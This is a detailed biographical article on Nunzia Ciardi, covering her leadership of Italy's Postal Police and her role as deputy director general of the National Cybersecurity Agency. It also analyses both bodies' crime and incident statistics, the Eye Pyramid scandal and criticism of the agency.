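# Nunzia Ciardi: from head of Italy's Postal Police to deputy director of the National Cybersecurity Agency

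## Police career and leadership of the Postal Police

Nunzia Ciardi is an Italian police official and the deputy director general of the National Cybersecurity Agency (Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale, ACN), the government body that works to protect Italy's networks and computer systems. She has held the post since 16 September 2021, according to a conference biography, Womentech's *Nunzia Ciardi*. Zazoom's *Ciardi* (2026), a notice of her interview with the newspaper la Repubblica, still listed her as deputy director in November 2026.

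Before joining the National Cybersecurity Agency, Ciardi ran the Postal and Communications Police (Polizia Postale e delle Comunicazioni), the branch of the State Police that investigates cybercrime. Nearly everything on public record about her police career is from those years.

### The Postal Police

The State Police (Polizia di Stato) is Italy's civilian national police force and answers to the Ministry of the Interior. It was a military body until a reform in 1981, and its postal branch dates from the same year. As its name suggests, the branch originally guarded post offices, escorted valuables and investigated offences against the secrecy of correspondence. A decree of 1 March 1998 set up the Postal and Communications Police Service, the central office in Rome that directs the branch. Over the next two decades, computer crime made the older duties marginal, according to *Venti di cybersicurezza*,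 an article that the Service's director signed in the State Police magazine *Poliziamoderna* in July 2018.

At that time the branch had 20 regional offices and 80 smaller sections, according to Poliziamoderna's *Fari nella Rete*, from the same month. Womentech puts the staff at two thousand. The Service had three national centres. One was the online police station, a website where people can ask for advice, report a suspicious page or start a formal complaint. The other two handled much of the work the branch is known for.

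CNAIPIC, the centre for the protection of critical infrastructure, is the only Interior Ministry body responsible for dealing with computer crimes against organisations that provide water, energy, transport, telecommunications, finance and public administration. It works largely through agreements between the chief of police and the heads of companies or public bodies. Under these agreements, the two sides exchange warnings about vulnerabilities and attacks, try to trace where attacks came from, and maintain an emergency contact line. Seven organisations signed in 2017, including Rome's airports and the motorway company Autostrade per l'Italia. Another seven had signed by July 2018, including the electricity grid operator Terna and the bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena. In May 2018, a legislative decree implementing the EU's first directive on network security also made the Postal Police the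 national law enforcement authority under that directive.

CNCPO, the centre against online child sexual abuse material, searches the open and dark web for such material and for adults who approach children. Sites it identifies go on a blacklist, created under a 2006 law, that blocks access to them from Italy. The branch also monitors the web for terrorist propaganda and recruitment.

### Education and earlier work

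Ciardi has a law degree and had worked for more than thirty years when she joined ACN, according to another event biography, 5G Italy's *Nunzia Ciardi*. Her event biographies do not include the name of her university or any post she held before the directorship.

The biographies give a little more detail about her international work, but no dates. According to 5G Italy, she has represented Italy in the cybercrime taskforce of Europol, the EU's police agency. Two bodies have similar names. The Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce (J-CAT), which started in September 2014, is a team at Europol that coordinates investigations across borders. The Parliament Magazine's *Dods EU Alert* (2014) lists a separate EU Cybercrime Taskforce among J-CAT's founders, along with the FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency. Representing a country fits the EU Cybercrime Taskforce better than an investigating team,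 but the biography's wording leaves both possible.

Her other European credit is EU OF2CEN (On-line Fraud Cyber Centre and Expert Network). It grew out of OF2CEN, an Italian platform that the Postal Police built in 2010 to connect the Service, its regional offices and participating banks. When a fraud is discovered, all of them receive the details at the same time. Each bank can then blacklist the data and protect its own customers without waiting for an investigation to finish. Speed matters because stolen money moves quickly, often to accounts outside Europe where the police have little chance of recovering it.

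According to the Polizia di Stato, the State Police and the Italian banking association's research centre presented the platform at a Milan conference on financial cybercrime in October 2014. A European project followed from January 2015 to December 2017. Cybil's *On-line Fraud Cyber Centre and Expert Network* says the project aimed to define a partnership for police forces and financial companies in different member states to share information on fraud by organised crime. 5G Italy lists Ciardi among the participants but doesn't describe her role. The Italian platform was already several years old when she became director.

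### Eye Pyramid and the change of director

The post of director of the Service fell vacant in January 2017, during a spying scandal. The outgoing director, Roberto Di Legami, was a former anti-mafia investigator from Palermo who had headed Europol's organised crime department from 1999 to 2008. He joined the Postal Police in 2010, led its offices in Sicily and Lazio, and became director in July 2015, according to FOSI's *Roberto Di Legami*.

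The scandal took its name from Eye Pyramid, a piece of malware that gives an intruder full remote control of an infected computer. On 26 January 2016 a manager at ENAV, the company that runs Italy's air traffic control, received an email from a law firm with which the manager had never had any dealings. An outside company examined the message, and it then went to CNAIPIC, where analysts found malware in the attachment. From the attachment investigators worked back to a server that held the configuration files of the infected machines, and so to the whole hidden network, as Blitz Quotidiano reported. Police arrested Giulio Occhionero, a nuclear engineer, and his sister Francesca Maria. The accusation was that they had spied for years on Italian politicians and institutions. (ENAV was one of the organisations that signed a protection agreement with CNAIPIC in 2018.)

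How much the two had obtained was less clear than the first headlines suggested. The Rome court's detention order listed 18,327 usernames but only 1,793 passwords, as Schiaffino (2017) pointed out the day after the news broke. A shorter list of 674 accounts in politics and business included passwords for 29. The order did not show whether anyone had broken into the accounts of Matteo Renzi, the former prime minister, or Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank.

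On the evening of 10 January 2017 the chief of police, Franco Gabrielli, removed Di Legami and assigned him to other duties, reportedly because he had failed to tell the police leadership about the inquiry in time. Blitz Quotidiano added, as one reason among others, that he had underestimated its importance. These press accounts do not quote Gabrielli. Di Legami confirmed the removal to Il Messaggero, saying that he didn't know what to say and that "this is a surprise". He also told the paper that eight months of inquiries had turned up no blackmail and no sale of information.

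He had already run into trouble over a circular he issued the previous summer on how officers should behave on social media, according to a report by the news agency ANSA carried by Blitz Quotidiano. Ilaria Cucchi, whose brother Stefano had died in custody in 2009, took a line about commentators seeking visibility to refer to her and complained to Gabrielli in an open letter. Gabrielli met her at the ministry a few days later. It is unclear whether this influenced the January decision.

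Neither outlet named a successor. Ciardi was director by 3 July 2018, when Poliziamoderna gave her that title in *Fari nella Rete*. She was therefore appointed between January 2017 and July 2018, but her event biographies don't give the date. She may have followed Di Legami directly, but these sources don't rule out an interim director, so they don't establish that her term began in January 2017.

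Womentech also describes her as the first woman to lead the Postal Police. This is plausible, since Di Legami before her was a man, and so is Ivano Gabrielli, who was director when the branch marked its 25th anniversary in 2023. But the claim comes from a biography for an event at which she spoke, and confirming it would require a full list of directors since 1998, or since 1981 counting the earlier postal branch. Women had reached senior posts below director. A Poliziamoderna article on women in the force counted 309 in the Postal Police and singled out Elvira D'Amato, who had by then run CNCPO for years.

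### The branch's record, 2017 to 2021

The Postal Police publishes a report on its work at the end of each year, and local newspapers reprint it with figures for their own region. Ciardi was director for at least the second half of 2018, the year covered by the report that Tarantini Time published in Puglia. The 2021 report, published by Tuscia Times as *Resoconto attività Polizia Postale e delle Comunicazioni Anno 2021*, runs to December, more than three months after she left for ACN. The table compares the national figures from both reports.

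| | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests for online child abuse material and grooming | 46 | 137 |
| People reported to prosecutors for the same offences | 668 | 1,400 |
| Websites checked for child abuse material | 33,086 | over 29,000 |
| Websites added to the blacklist | 2,182 | 2,539 |
| Money lost in cyber fraud against businesses | €38.4 million | over €36 million |
| Part of it recovered | about €9 million | €17 million |
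| Web spaces monitored for terrorism and extremism | about 36,000 | over 117,000 |

Some of these rows are only roughly comparable. The 2018 child protection figures are the sum of two categories, abuse material and grooming, which the 2021 report combines. The last row covers mainly jihadist material in 2018, while the 2021 figure also includes the far right and anarchist groups.

Growth was steepest in child protection. The number of minors who were victims of online offences against the person rose from 104 in 2016 to 177 in 2017 and 202 in 2018, all of them aged between 14 and 17. The branch attributed this to the growing number of teenagers online. Most of the rise came between 2016 and 2017, at or before the start of any term Ciardi can have served. The count also depends on how many victims come forward, so it can't show by itself that the internet became twice as dangerous in two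 years.

In 2021, the second year of the pandemic, CNCPO coordinated 5,515 investigations, 70% more than the year before and apparently almost four times the 2019 level. These increases, given as percentages in the 2021 report, imply about 1,400 cases in 2019 and 3,200 in 2020. The caseload thus more than doubled in 2020, the year of the first lockdowns, while arrests barely rose until 2021, going from roughly 60 in 2019 to 70 in 2020 and then 137. Such a lag would be expected if investigators needed months to make arrests in the new cases, though the reports do not explain it.

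Some of the work concerned threats that were new or made famous by the press. From 2017 CNCPO looked for victims and organisers of "Blue Whale", a supposed online game that urged teenagers to harm themselves. About 700 reports came in, and 270 led to referrals to prosecutors. In 2018 there were 940 cases of online blackmail and only two arrests in Italy. However, in a joint operation with the Moroccan gendarmerie, the police traced the money from sexual extortion, and 23 people were arrested in Morocco.

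Businesses lost about the same amount to fraud in 2018 and 2021, but the share recovered rose from under a quarter to nearly half. Typically, criminals break into the correspondence between two companies, or pose as a chief executive, and divert a payment to their own account. The branch credits OF2CEN for the 2018 recoveries and prompt action by its officers for those of 2021. The improvement may be real, but the two reports define the losses slightly differently, and stopping one or two large transfers in time could noticeably change a total of this size.

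In 2018 the Italian police took part in Emma4, an operation with 30 European countries and Europol against "money mules", people who open bank accounts in their own names to receive stolen funds. In Italy they identified 101 mules and arrested 50. The 2018 report gives 320 fraudulent transactions worth about €34 million, with €20 million blocked or recovered through OF2CEN. But according to the same report, the branch recovered less than half that amount from business fraud in the whole year. Perhaps the larger figure includes money that banks froze but had not yet returned, or transactions outside Italy. Until someone reconciles the two figures, neither reliably measures how well the platform worked.

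Other cases from 2018 better illustrate the branch's daily work. In March, an operation with the Romanian authorities led to 133 people being reported for large-scale fraud and money laundering, and investigators found the first signs that mafia-type groups were taking an interest in financial cybercrime. In July, a court ordered the detention of 14 people over a "SIM swap" scheme, in which complicit phone dealers replaced victims' SIM cards so that the thieves received the one-time codes banks sent by text message. The 2018 report attributes these operations to the branch and its centres and does not name Ciardi in connection with any of them. She was responsible for the office that ran or coordinated them, but that reveals little about which decisions were hers.

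The same caution applies to the infrastructure figures. CNAIPIC sent out 55,843 security alerts in 2018, almost double the number for 2017, and opened 68 investigations. Part of the increase reflects the network's growth, since more agreements with companies mean more recipients for alerts, and the chief of police, not Ciardi, signed those agreements. Attempts to hack critical infrastructure rose by 246% from 2019 to 2020, according to Decode39's *Head of Italy’s cyber police on the dark side of digitalisation*, which drew on an interview with Ciardi from her last months in the job. She described the pandemic as a "historical and evolutionary acceleration", saying that remote working had rushed company and government business online and that crime had followed.

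Tuscia Times reports that CNAIPIC handled 434 significant attacks and issued 524 alerts in 2021. Digits are very probably missing from these figures, since they would mean that alerts had fallen by 99% in three years while attacks were rising. According to the same report, 187 people were referred to prosecutors for attacks on critical systems and related offences, compared with 15 in 2018, which fits the general trend much better.

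Prevention campaigns in schools reached far more people than any investigation. The main one, a travelling campaign called *Una vita da social* ("A life on social media"), had reached about 1.5 million pupils by July 2018 and more than 1.7 million by the end of that year, along with 180,000 parents and 100,000 teachers. These totals count from the start of the campaign, which was already in its fifth edition in 2018, so Ciardi inherited it and kept it going. A second campaign, *#Cuoriconnessi* ("Connected hearts"), showed 30,000 pupils a documentary and had young victims of online bullying and violence tell their own stories. The branch reported audience sizes but not whether pupils behaved differently afterwards.

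Ciardi had been at ACN for about three months when the 2021 report appeared, and its best-known case came after she left the Postal Police. Shortly before the report was published, the Postal Police broke up a ring selling forged Green Passes, the certificates that Italians needed during the pandemic to enter many public places. The forgers had tricked pharmacists into giving up their passwords, through false emails and phone calls that seemed to come from the regional health service, and had then recorded vaccinations that never took place. The official checking app accepted the resulting passes. Officers searched 15 suspected organisers and 67 of their customers, and had found 120 false passes by the time of the report. In October 2022 the Postal Police's 20 regional offices became 18 cybersecurity centres, as Ivano Gabrielli explained in Poliziamoderna's *25 anni di Postale*.

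## Deputy director general of the National Cybersecurity Agency

Ciardi joined ACN in September 2021, three months after Mario Draghi's government created it by decree-law on 14 June. The rules setting out the deputy director's duties did not yet exist.

### Why Italy created the agency

A decree-law takes effect at once and Parliament converts it into ordinary law afterwards, so the government must justify the urgency. The preamble to the agency's founding decree, *Decreto-legge 14 giugno 2021, n. 82* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2021), cites recent attacks on the networks of European countries and other partners, with effects that could spread through whole systems. Italy had also promised a cybersecurity agency in its post-pandemic recovery plan, which ministers had approved that April.

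Another reason was that too many offices shared the work. The Ministry of Economic Development supervised network security under EU rules, the department that coordinates the secret services had its own cyber functions, and the Agency for Digital Italy wrote technical guidelines for public offices. The decree-law moved all of this to ACN and made it responsible for the "national cybersecurity perimeter", a 2019 set of stricter rules for systems that essential state functions depend on.

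ACN drafts the national cybersecurity strategy, coordinates public bodies, certifies products and represents Italy in international cooperation on cybersecurity. It inspects organisations and can fine them. Its technical team, CSIRT Italia, receives reports of attacks and helps the victims recover. ACN aims to keep systems working and their data safe, whereas the police try to identify offenders and collect evidence for prosecutors. The decree-law did not change the interior minister's powers over public security and allowed ACN to ask the police for help.

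On 15 June 2026 the agency's CSIRT Italia warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in an extension for Joomla, a program for building websites. In July attackers used the same flaw to alter pages on more than 60 Italian sites, most of them belonging to local authorities, according to ACN's *Operational Summary Luglio 2026* (2026). That month the agency also searched for similarly compromised websites, found 1,074 installations and alerted the owners or their hosting providers. The Joomla attacks did little damage, but they came at least two weeks after the public warning. ACN depends on thousands of other organisations to act on its warnings.

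### The deputy's appointment and powers

The prime minister alone appoints and removes the director general and the deputy, after informing the chair of COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the secret services. The prime minister can delegate most other responsibilities for cybersecurity to a junior minister or minister without portfolio, known as the "delegated authority". On 13 September 2021, three days before Ciardi's appointment, Draghi delegated these responsibilities to Franco Gabrielli, who had been chief of police when Ciardi was running the Postal Police. Gabrielli had no formal power to appoint her, and it is unclear how much his opinion counted.

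The decree-law requires the director general, but not the deputy, to have documented high-level experience of managing innovation. Officials from the public administration serve on secondment or under a similar arrangement, so Ciardi could take the post without resigning from the police.

Each term lasts at most four years, and the prime minister can renew it for up to four more. Ciardi's first term therefore had to end by mid-September 2025. She was still deputy in 2026, so her appointment must have been renewed or extended, almost certainly by Giorgia Meloni, prime minister since October 2022. The date of the renewal and the length of the new term are unclear. The eight-year limit allows her to stay until September 2029.

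The Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Decreto del Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri 9 dicembre 2021, n. 223* (2021) sets out the deputy's duties. The deputy helps the director general run the agency and takes over when he is absent. She also oversees any departments, called services, that he assigns to her by written order, so each new director general can change her portfolio.

He can also delegate to her the chair of four bodies:

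- the Cybersecurity Nucleus, which brings ministries and agencies together to prepare for and manage crises
- the interministerial group on the national cybersecurity perimeter
- the committee that links the authorities responsible for network security in different sectors
- the agency's scientific advisory committee

Ciardi draws some of her influence from rules that require the director general to consult his deputy before he adopts the strategic plan or the budget, or decides on appointments, promotions and transfers. The deputy also sits with him on a top committee for strategic decisions, chaired by the prime minister or the delegated authority.

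The director general still makes the final decision in these matters. He is the agency's legal representative, and the decree-law gives COPASIR the right to call him to a hearing, without mentioning the deputy. The government submits the agency's annual report to Parliament. Alfredo Mantovano, the undersecretary responsible for cybersecurity and the secret services, sent in ACN's *Relazione annuale al Parlamento 2025* (2026) on 19 May 2026. Ciardi may have supervised the work behind a given result, but other people are formally responsible for it.

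### Three directors general

The agency's first director general was Roberto Baldoni, a computer science professor. The Meloni government did not much appreciate him, according to Startmag's *Who is Andrea Quacivi, the new head of the Cybersecurity Agency*, and on 9 March 2023 it appointed Bruno Frattasi in his place. Baldoni later became an adviser on cybersecurity and technology at the Italian embassy in Washington.

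Frattasi had previously been prefect of Rome, the central government's representative in the province. His four-year term would have ended in March 2027, but he resigned in May 2026 "for personal reasons", as Perrone reported in *Cybersecurity changes*. Startmag linked his departure to long-standing tension with Mantovano and to several damaging incidents, above all an attack on the Uffizi Galleries in Florence, but it quoted neither man, so this is the press's interpretation. Perrone wrote that Mantovano had the main say in choosing a successor and that the two favourites were Andrea Quacivi and Lamberto Giannini, the prefect of Rome.

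Quacivi became head of the agency in June 2026, according to Zazoom's *Parla il capo dell' Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale* (2026), a notice of a newspaper interview with him. He has a degree in economics and worked for the consultancy Arthur Andersen and the phone company Wind before moving in 2007 to Sogei, the finance ministry's IT company, which he led from 2017. He was still head of the agency in mid-November, when he warned about faster and cheaper attacks in il Giornale's *Guerra ibrida, l’allarme del capo dell’Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale* (2026).

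He soon began replacing Frattasi's team. Iannaccone (2026), in *All’agenzia nazionale per la cybersicurezza inizia il nuovo corso by Mantovano*, reported that Marco Ludovico, a former journalist at Il Sole 24 Ore, would take over communications in August and that many others were leaving or at risk of losing their posts.

Ciardi remained deputy through two changes of director general and one change of government. A gallery on the news site Formiche, *Le sfide dell’intelligenza artificiale raccontate dalle donne. Le foto* (2026), shows her and Quacivi at the same event in June, and she was still deputy in November. By then she had served for more than five years, longer than Baldoni or Frattasi. It is hard to say how much influence that gave her, since the deputy's portfolio depends on the director general.

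### The half-year figures of July 2026

Ciardi also presents the agency's work in public. On 24 July 2026, about seven weeks after Quacivi took over, she explained its results for the first half of the year in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ciardi (Acn): “More reports on cyber risk”* (2026). ACN had handled 2,171 cases, 47% more than in the same period of 2025, and the notifications it received had risen by 310%. She said the increase should not be read as a deterioration in the country's cybersecurity.

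She attributed this to NIS 2, the EU directive that requires organisations in important sectors to manage cyber risk and report serious incidents. Italy adopted it in September 2024, but the reporting duty took full effect only in January 2026. According to Perrone, it covers about 22,000 organisations, half of them private companies. Other parts of the law are still being phased in. In a decision of 13 April, ACN (2026) gave organisations that joined the list of covered organisations during 2026 until 31 July 2027 to adopt the required security measures.

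A duty to report attacks can raise the number of notifications even if the number of attacks stays the same. For example, if companies suffer 500 serious attacks every six months and a new law leads them to report 400 instead of 100, notifications rise by 300%.

The real figures partly follow this pattern. ACN received 1,160 notifications, a rise of 310%, which implies about 283 a year earlier and an increase of about 877. Organisations covered by NIS 2 sent 953, including 690 from first-time reporters, and the other 207 were voluntary. Cases rose much less than notifications, which makes sense because CSIRT Italia also learns of attacks from public sources, commercial data and its foreign counterparts, and would have recorded some of the newly reported cases anyway.

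The English version of the interview, an AI translation, calls the 2,171 cases "incidents". ACN's statistics define an incident as a case with a confirmed impact and an event as any occurrence the agency handles. Zazoom's *Ciardi Acn* (2026), a summary of the Italian original, uses "2.171 eventi" (events).

ACN's monthly figures confirm this reading. There were 174 incidents in February, 313 in March and 182 in June, and February's reported percentage change implies about 109 in January, for a total of roughly 780 in those four months. To reach 2,171 incidents for the half-year, April and May would each have needed about 700, more than twice the March figure. A total of 2,171 events fits easily, since there were more than 420 events in each of February, March and June.

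The 47% rise appears to be based on a revised count for the first half of 2025. ACN's *Operational Summary 1° Semestre 2025* (2025) counted 1,549 events in that period, which would make the rise only 40%. But Televideo Rai's *Cybersicurezza, più attacchi in Italia* later gave a total of 2,729 for 2025, and ACN's *Operational Summary II Semestre 2025* (2026) put 1,253 of these in the second half. That leaves 1,476 for the first half, and 2,171 is 47% more than 1,476. ACN warns readers that it may revise its counts.

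The table compares these figures with those for 2024 from LaPresse's *cybersecurity acn report incidents nearly doubled in 2024* (2025). The first-half figures for 2025 are the annual totals minus the second-half figures.

| Period | Events | Incidents with confirmed impact |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,979 | 573 |
| 2025 | 2,729 | 615 |
| First half of 2025 | 1,476 | 311 |
| First half of 2026 | 2,171 | about 780 in January, February, March and June alone |

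Ciardi's explanation is probably right for notifications but less certain for events. Events had already grown by 40% in 2024 and 38% in 2025, before the NIS 2 duty was fully in force, so 47% is only slightly above the trend. Some of the earlier growth may also have come from wider reporting, because a law of June 2024 introduced other notification duties. But Ciardi's slides for the Security Summit in Milan on 17 March 2026, published by Clusit (2026), the Italian information security association, show 507 incidents in Italy in 2025, up 42% and a national record. Attacks were probably increasing as well, and the half-year totals can't separate that increase from the effect of wider reporting.

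The incident figures are even harder to interpret, because there were more than twice as many incidents in four months of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. ACN argues that impacts have not risen with wider reporting and are in line with the average of previous months. Most of those months also fall after the reporting duty began, so the comparison doesn't show whether impacts have grown since 2025.

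Her best evidence of improvement is the fall in ransomware cases, in which attackers lock or encrypt data and demand payment. The agency recorded 181, down from 206, even though many more organisations were reporting under the new duty. The number of compromised systems fell more sharply, from 4,408 to 1,560.

DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, fell by 32% to 407. Ciardi saw this as a sign of better defences, but these attacks come in waves when activist groups choose a target. They peaked in February, during the Milan-Cortina Winter Olympics, and ACN attributed July's fall in events partly to the absence of such campaigns.

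Ciardi said in the interview that the agency had sent over 12,000 communications in six months, but the agency's own figures imply that it sent 8,754 in June alone, so she was probably counting a narrower category of message.

### Criticism of the agency

Most of the criticism in 2025 and 2026 concerned attacks that ACN had not prevented. Data belonging to the state railways appeared on the dark web after a breach at Almaviva, an IT company. According to Startmag, intruders may have controlled the Uffizi's security system since the summer of 2025, though the story broke only in February 2026. In early May 2026 a failure of the justice ministry's IT system, which Startmag describes as a malfunction rather than an attack, disrupted offices across the country. ACN does not run any of these systems, but it exists to make such organisations harder to disrupt, so it is fair to ask what it had told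 them beforehand and whether they had acted on it.

Frattasi responded by citing the Winter Olympics, where DDoS attacks on institutional websites did not affect digital services. Ciardi later gave figures that support him. Only 6% of the incidents recorded that February took a site offline, and never for more than 15 minutes. But keeping a website up during a flood of traffic is a different problem from detecting an intruder who has been inside a network for months, which was the critics' concern about the Uffizi.

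The newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano reported in 2025 that ACN had hired relatives and friends of politicians and senior officials, often without suitable qualifications. Their salaries were high because the law ties the agency's pay to that of the Bank of Italy. Startmag's summary of the investigation includes no reply from ACN to the hiring allegations. The newspaper also reported that private phone numbers of the country's highest officials were accessible online. Startmag quotes Frattasi's staff calling this a "hoax", and the newspaper stood by its story.

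Neither Startmag nor Perrone mentions Ciardi in connection with any of these controversies. The one over hiring is the most closely related to her role, since the director general must consult the deputy before making appointments. This requirement doesn't show what advice she gave or that she supported any of the disputed appointments.

The agency's place in government is also disputed. In September 2025 Nino Minardo, who chairs the defence committee of the Chamber of Deputies, proposed a bill to give the armed forces a more operational role in cyberspace. Perrone reported that it stalled partly because of Mantovano's caution. In November 2026 a critic named only as Mancini in Zazoom's *Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale Mancini* (2026) said that placing ACN outside the intelligence services had been a mistake. Moving it there would reverse part of the 2021 reform. The move might give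 ACN faster access to secret information about attackers. But ACN also relies on companies to report their own failures, including through the 207 voluntary notifications, and some companies might be less willing to report to a secret service.

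## Honours, teaching and public statements

Ciardi has won two awards, one in her last days at the Postal Police and one as deputy director general of ACN. Both come from private organisations that promote women's careers.

### Awards

Inspiring Fifty is a list of prominent women in technology. Digital entrepreneurs Janneke Niessen and Joelle Frijters launched it in the Netherlands in 2015 to give girls role models. For the second Italian edition, in 2021, a jury from business and universities chose fifty women from more than 200 applications (Politecnico di Milano, 2021).

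Gambarini (2021), in *Hi tech, le 50 donne più influenti*, presented the fifty winners in Corriere della Sera on 6 September 2021. She argued that the list was needed because women held only two in ten computing and communications jobs in Europe, and just 18.9% of Italy's women graduates had chosen science, mathematics or technology. Most of the winners were scientists, company founders or managers. Ciardi, a law graduate and so an unusual choice for such a list, appeared under "public administration" as director of the Postal Police. She moved to ACN ten days later, so the award belongs to her police career. Gambarini did not explain why the jury chose each winner. The Italian winners also became candidates for a European list due in spring 2022, but Ciardi's later biographies do not mention a place on it.

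The Marisa Bellisario award, also called the Golden Apple, is older and better known in Italy. The Marisa Bellisario Foundation established it in 1989 for women who distinguish themselves in fields such as management, science, business and culture, according to Politecnico di Milano's *Arianna Adelaide Maurina Wins the 2023 Marisa Bellisario Prize* (2023). The 35th edition's ceremony took place in a Rome television studio on 15 June 2023, and the state channel Rai 1 broadcast it two days later. Gianni Letta chaired the examining committee, according to *35th Edition of the Marisa Bellisario Award* (2023), a notice from Almawave, whose chief executive won the management prize.

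Ciardi narrowly won in the category for institutions, according to Fondazione Marisa Bellisario's *35 anni di donne che fanno la differenza* (2023). Elisabetta Belloni, an earlier winner and the first woman to head Italy's security services, presented the prize. The foundation described Ciardi's work as defending the country from cyberattacks, while Womentech attributes the award to her "exemplary managerial professional career" in the institutions. Neither explanation cites a particular achievement, so the award recognises her career and offers little evidence of ACN's results.

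Her biographies do not mention any state decoration. They are short texts written for events, so she may hold one that the organisers left out.

### Committees, teaching and charity work

Two biographies contain most of the public information about Ciardi's roles outside office. The 5G Italy biography was written after she moved to ACN in September 2021 and probably before June 2023, since it lists only the first of her two awards. The Womentech biography lists both, so it is later.

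| Role | 5G Italy | Womentech |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific committee, Eurispes observatory on security | Yes | Yes |
| Scientific committee, Eurispes observatory on educational policies | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Women4Cyber | Yes | Yes |
| Scientific committee of a master's programme at Campus Bio-Medico | Yes | No |
| Teaching at universities, police academies and a defence college | Yes | No |
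| Ambassador for Telefono Rosa | No | Yes |

After June 2023, Ciardi held roles in two observatories at Eurispes, an Italian research institute. It is unclear whether she still holds them. The observatories match the two sides of her police work, investigation and prevention in schools, but the biographies don't describe what she contributed to either observatory.

The master's programme at Campus Bio-Medico, a university in Rome, is called "Homeland Security" and covers systems and methods for security and crisis management. As a member of its scientific committee, she would have advised on the course rather than taught it. 5G Italy also lists teaching at "several universities", at police academies and at the Centro Alti Studi per la Difesa, the armed forces' centre for advanced studies, but gives no subjects or dates. The later biography omits both the master's programme and the teaching.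 She may have given them up as her duties at ACN grew, or the organisers may have shortened the text.

Only the later biography lists Ciardi as an ambassador for Telefono Rosa, an association that helps women who have suffered violence. This suggests that she took on the role after joining ACN. She had already spoken about violence against women while head of the Postal Police.

The European Cyber Security Organisation launched Women4Cyber to bring more women into cybersecurity. Ciardi was on the initiative's council by 23 September 2019, when it first met, in Rome. She was one of three council members who spoke on a panel at the Chamber of Deputies after the meeting, according to a newsletter from Women4Cyber (2020). An older membership page, Women4Cyber's *Council*, lists her as an honorary member and gives her police title. Honorary members helped to publicise the organisation's goals,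 while the council as a whole advised on strategy.

Her role on the council appears to have ended. In *W4C Ambassadors*, Women4Cyber thanks the council members who served "from 2019-2025" and lists Ciardi, now with her ACN title, among the ambassadors, who speak at events, mentor newcomers and promote the organisation on social media. Biographies that still place her on the council are probably out of date.

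### Children, parents and reporting crimes

In 2018, while working for the Postal Police, Ciardi published a book with Sperling & Kupfer. Womentech's biography of her gives the title only in English, as *Use Your Head with the Smartphone*. The title suggests a practical guide, perhaps for teenagers or their parents, but the biography doesn't summarize the book.

In an undated article in Poliziamoderna, Ciardi recalled that until recently the police had advised parents to keep the computer in a shared room or a part of the house that people walk through, partly so that children wouldn't be left alone with it for long. Parents can't supervise a smartphone this way because children carry it with them, which may be why she spoke of the advice as something from the past.

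The same article gives her title as director of the first division of the Postal Police Service. She had therefore held a senior post at the central office in Rome before she took charge of the whole branch. Her event biographies leave out this post.

During the pandemic, Ciardi spoke at the online launch of *Interland: avventure digitali*, a children's book by Google that the State Police had endorsed. She called the web an "extraordinary opportunity" for children, who had used it to follow lessons and keep in touch with friends, but added that they also needed to understand it, according to Polizia di Stato's *Le avventure di “Nonno Agenore” per un Web più sicuro*. The Postal Police's school campaigns took the same approach and tried to teach children to use the internet safely instead of keeping them off it. Schools were teaching online by then, so children without internet access would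 have missed lessons.

Ciardi also urged victims to come forward. Blitz Quotidiano reported that in 2019, when the Chamber of Deputies marked sixty years since the first woman joined the police, she said that "the best ally of those who strike is silence". On the same occasion the chief of police, Franco Gabrielli, said that officers who ignore a woman's complaint fail her and discourage other women from seeking help.

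She was talking about violence against women, but the argument also applies to much of the crime that the Postal Police investigates. A teenager who is being blackmailed with intimate pictures may be too ashamed to tell anyone, and the blackmailer counts on that. Companies may also keep quiet about an attack, for example because they fear losing customers. At ACN, Ciardi has similarly welcomed the rise in notifications under NIS 2, which makes reporting compulsory, whereas the police could only encourage victims to come forward.

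Protecting children has been less prominent in her statements since 2021. ACN has no investigators working on abuse, and when she mentions schools now, she is usually discussing digital skills and the training of future specialists.

### Women in technology and the shortage of staff

Ciardi's public support for women in technology also began while she was in the police, with the Women4Cyber speech of September 2019, and has continued at ACN. She has shown it more by taking part in events than by making detailed proposals. At the 2023 Women Economic Forum in Rome, for example, she said she was pleased to address people who wanted to strengthen women's role in the world, then spent nearly all of her speech on artificial intelligence.

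Women4Cyber, the organisation she represents, wants to prepare women for cybersecurity by teaching them psychology, international relations, law and political science as well as technical subjects, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Women4Cyber*. This considerably widens the pool of candidates in Italy, where fewer than one in five women graduates has a scientific or technical degree.

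ACN made a similar appeal for both men and women in the summer of 2026. On 31 July, L'Opinionista's *Crescono gli attacchi informatici ma mancano i “difensori”* (2026) reported a shortage of "defenders" and the agency's view that Italy needs both technicians and humanities graduates. The article quoted Ciardi as saying that attackers often target Italy's public administrations, hospitals, companies and critical infrastructure.

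There is a good case for recruiting beyond engineering. Many of the frauds the Postal Police dealt with, from forged Green Passes to emails from fake chief executives, relied more on deceiving people than on advanced software. People who study language and behaviour can help recognise such tricks and design training that staff will remember. But they can't replace the specialists who find intruders inside a network, and a general appeal for both kinds of graduate doesn't establish how many of each the country needs.

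Vittorio Colao, who was minister for innovation in the Draghi government when it created ACN, has different priorities. In November 2026 he told la Repubblica that the sector needs more engineers and computer scientists and "a little less" of jurists and economists (Pace, 2026, *Serve un'accelerazione, più ingegneri e meno giuristi per la sfida hacker*). He complained that Italy specialises in certificates and formal procedures and neglects the substance. He wanted less attention to certified email and more to infrastructure, and feared that public bodies have no common design for their computer systems.

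Colao was not answering Ciardi, and their positions are partly compatible, since a psychologist who studies fraud is neither a jurist nor an economist. They conflict when an agency has limited posts to fill. ACN needs lawyers because it has to enforce NIS 2, though Colao might reply that this kind of paperwork is what worries him.

### Security and regulation

Since joining ACN, Ciardi has presented cybersecurity as something the rest of society depends on. She spoke on 9 July 2026 at a conference on geopolitics and technology in Rome, organised by the Med-Or Italian Foundation with the Luiss School of Government. She said that cybersecurity is no longer separate from other kinds of security and called it an "enabling factor" for societies whose structure has become digital, according to *Cybersicurezza, Ciardi (Acn)* (2026), an Adnkronos news agency report published by OlbiaNotizie.

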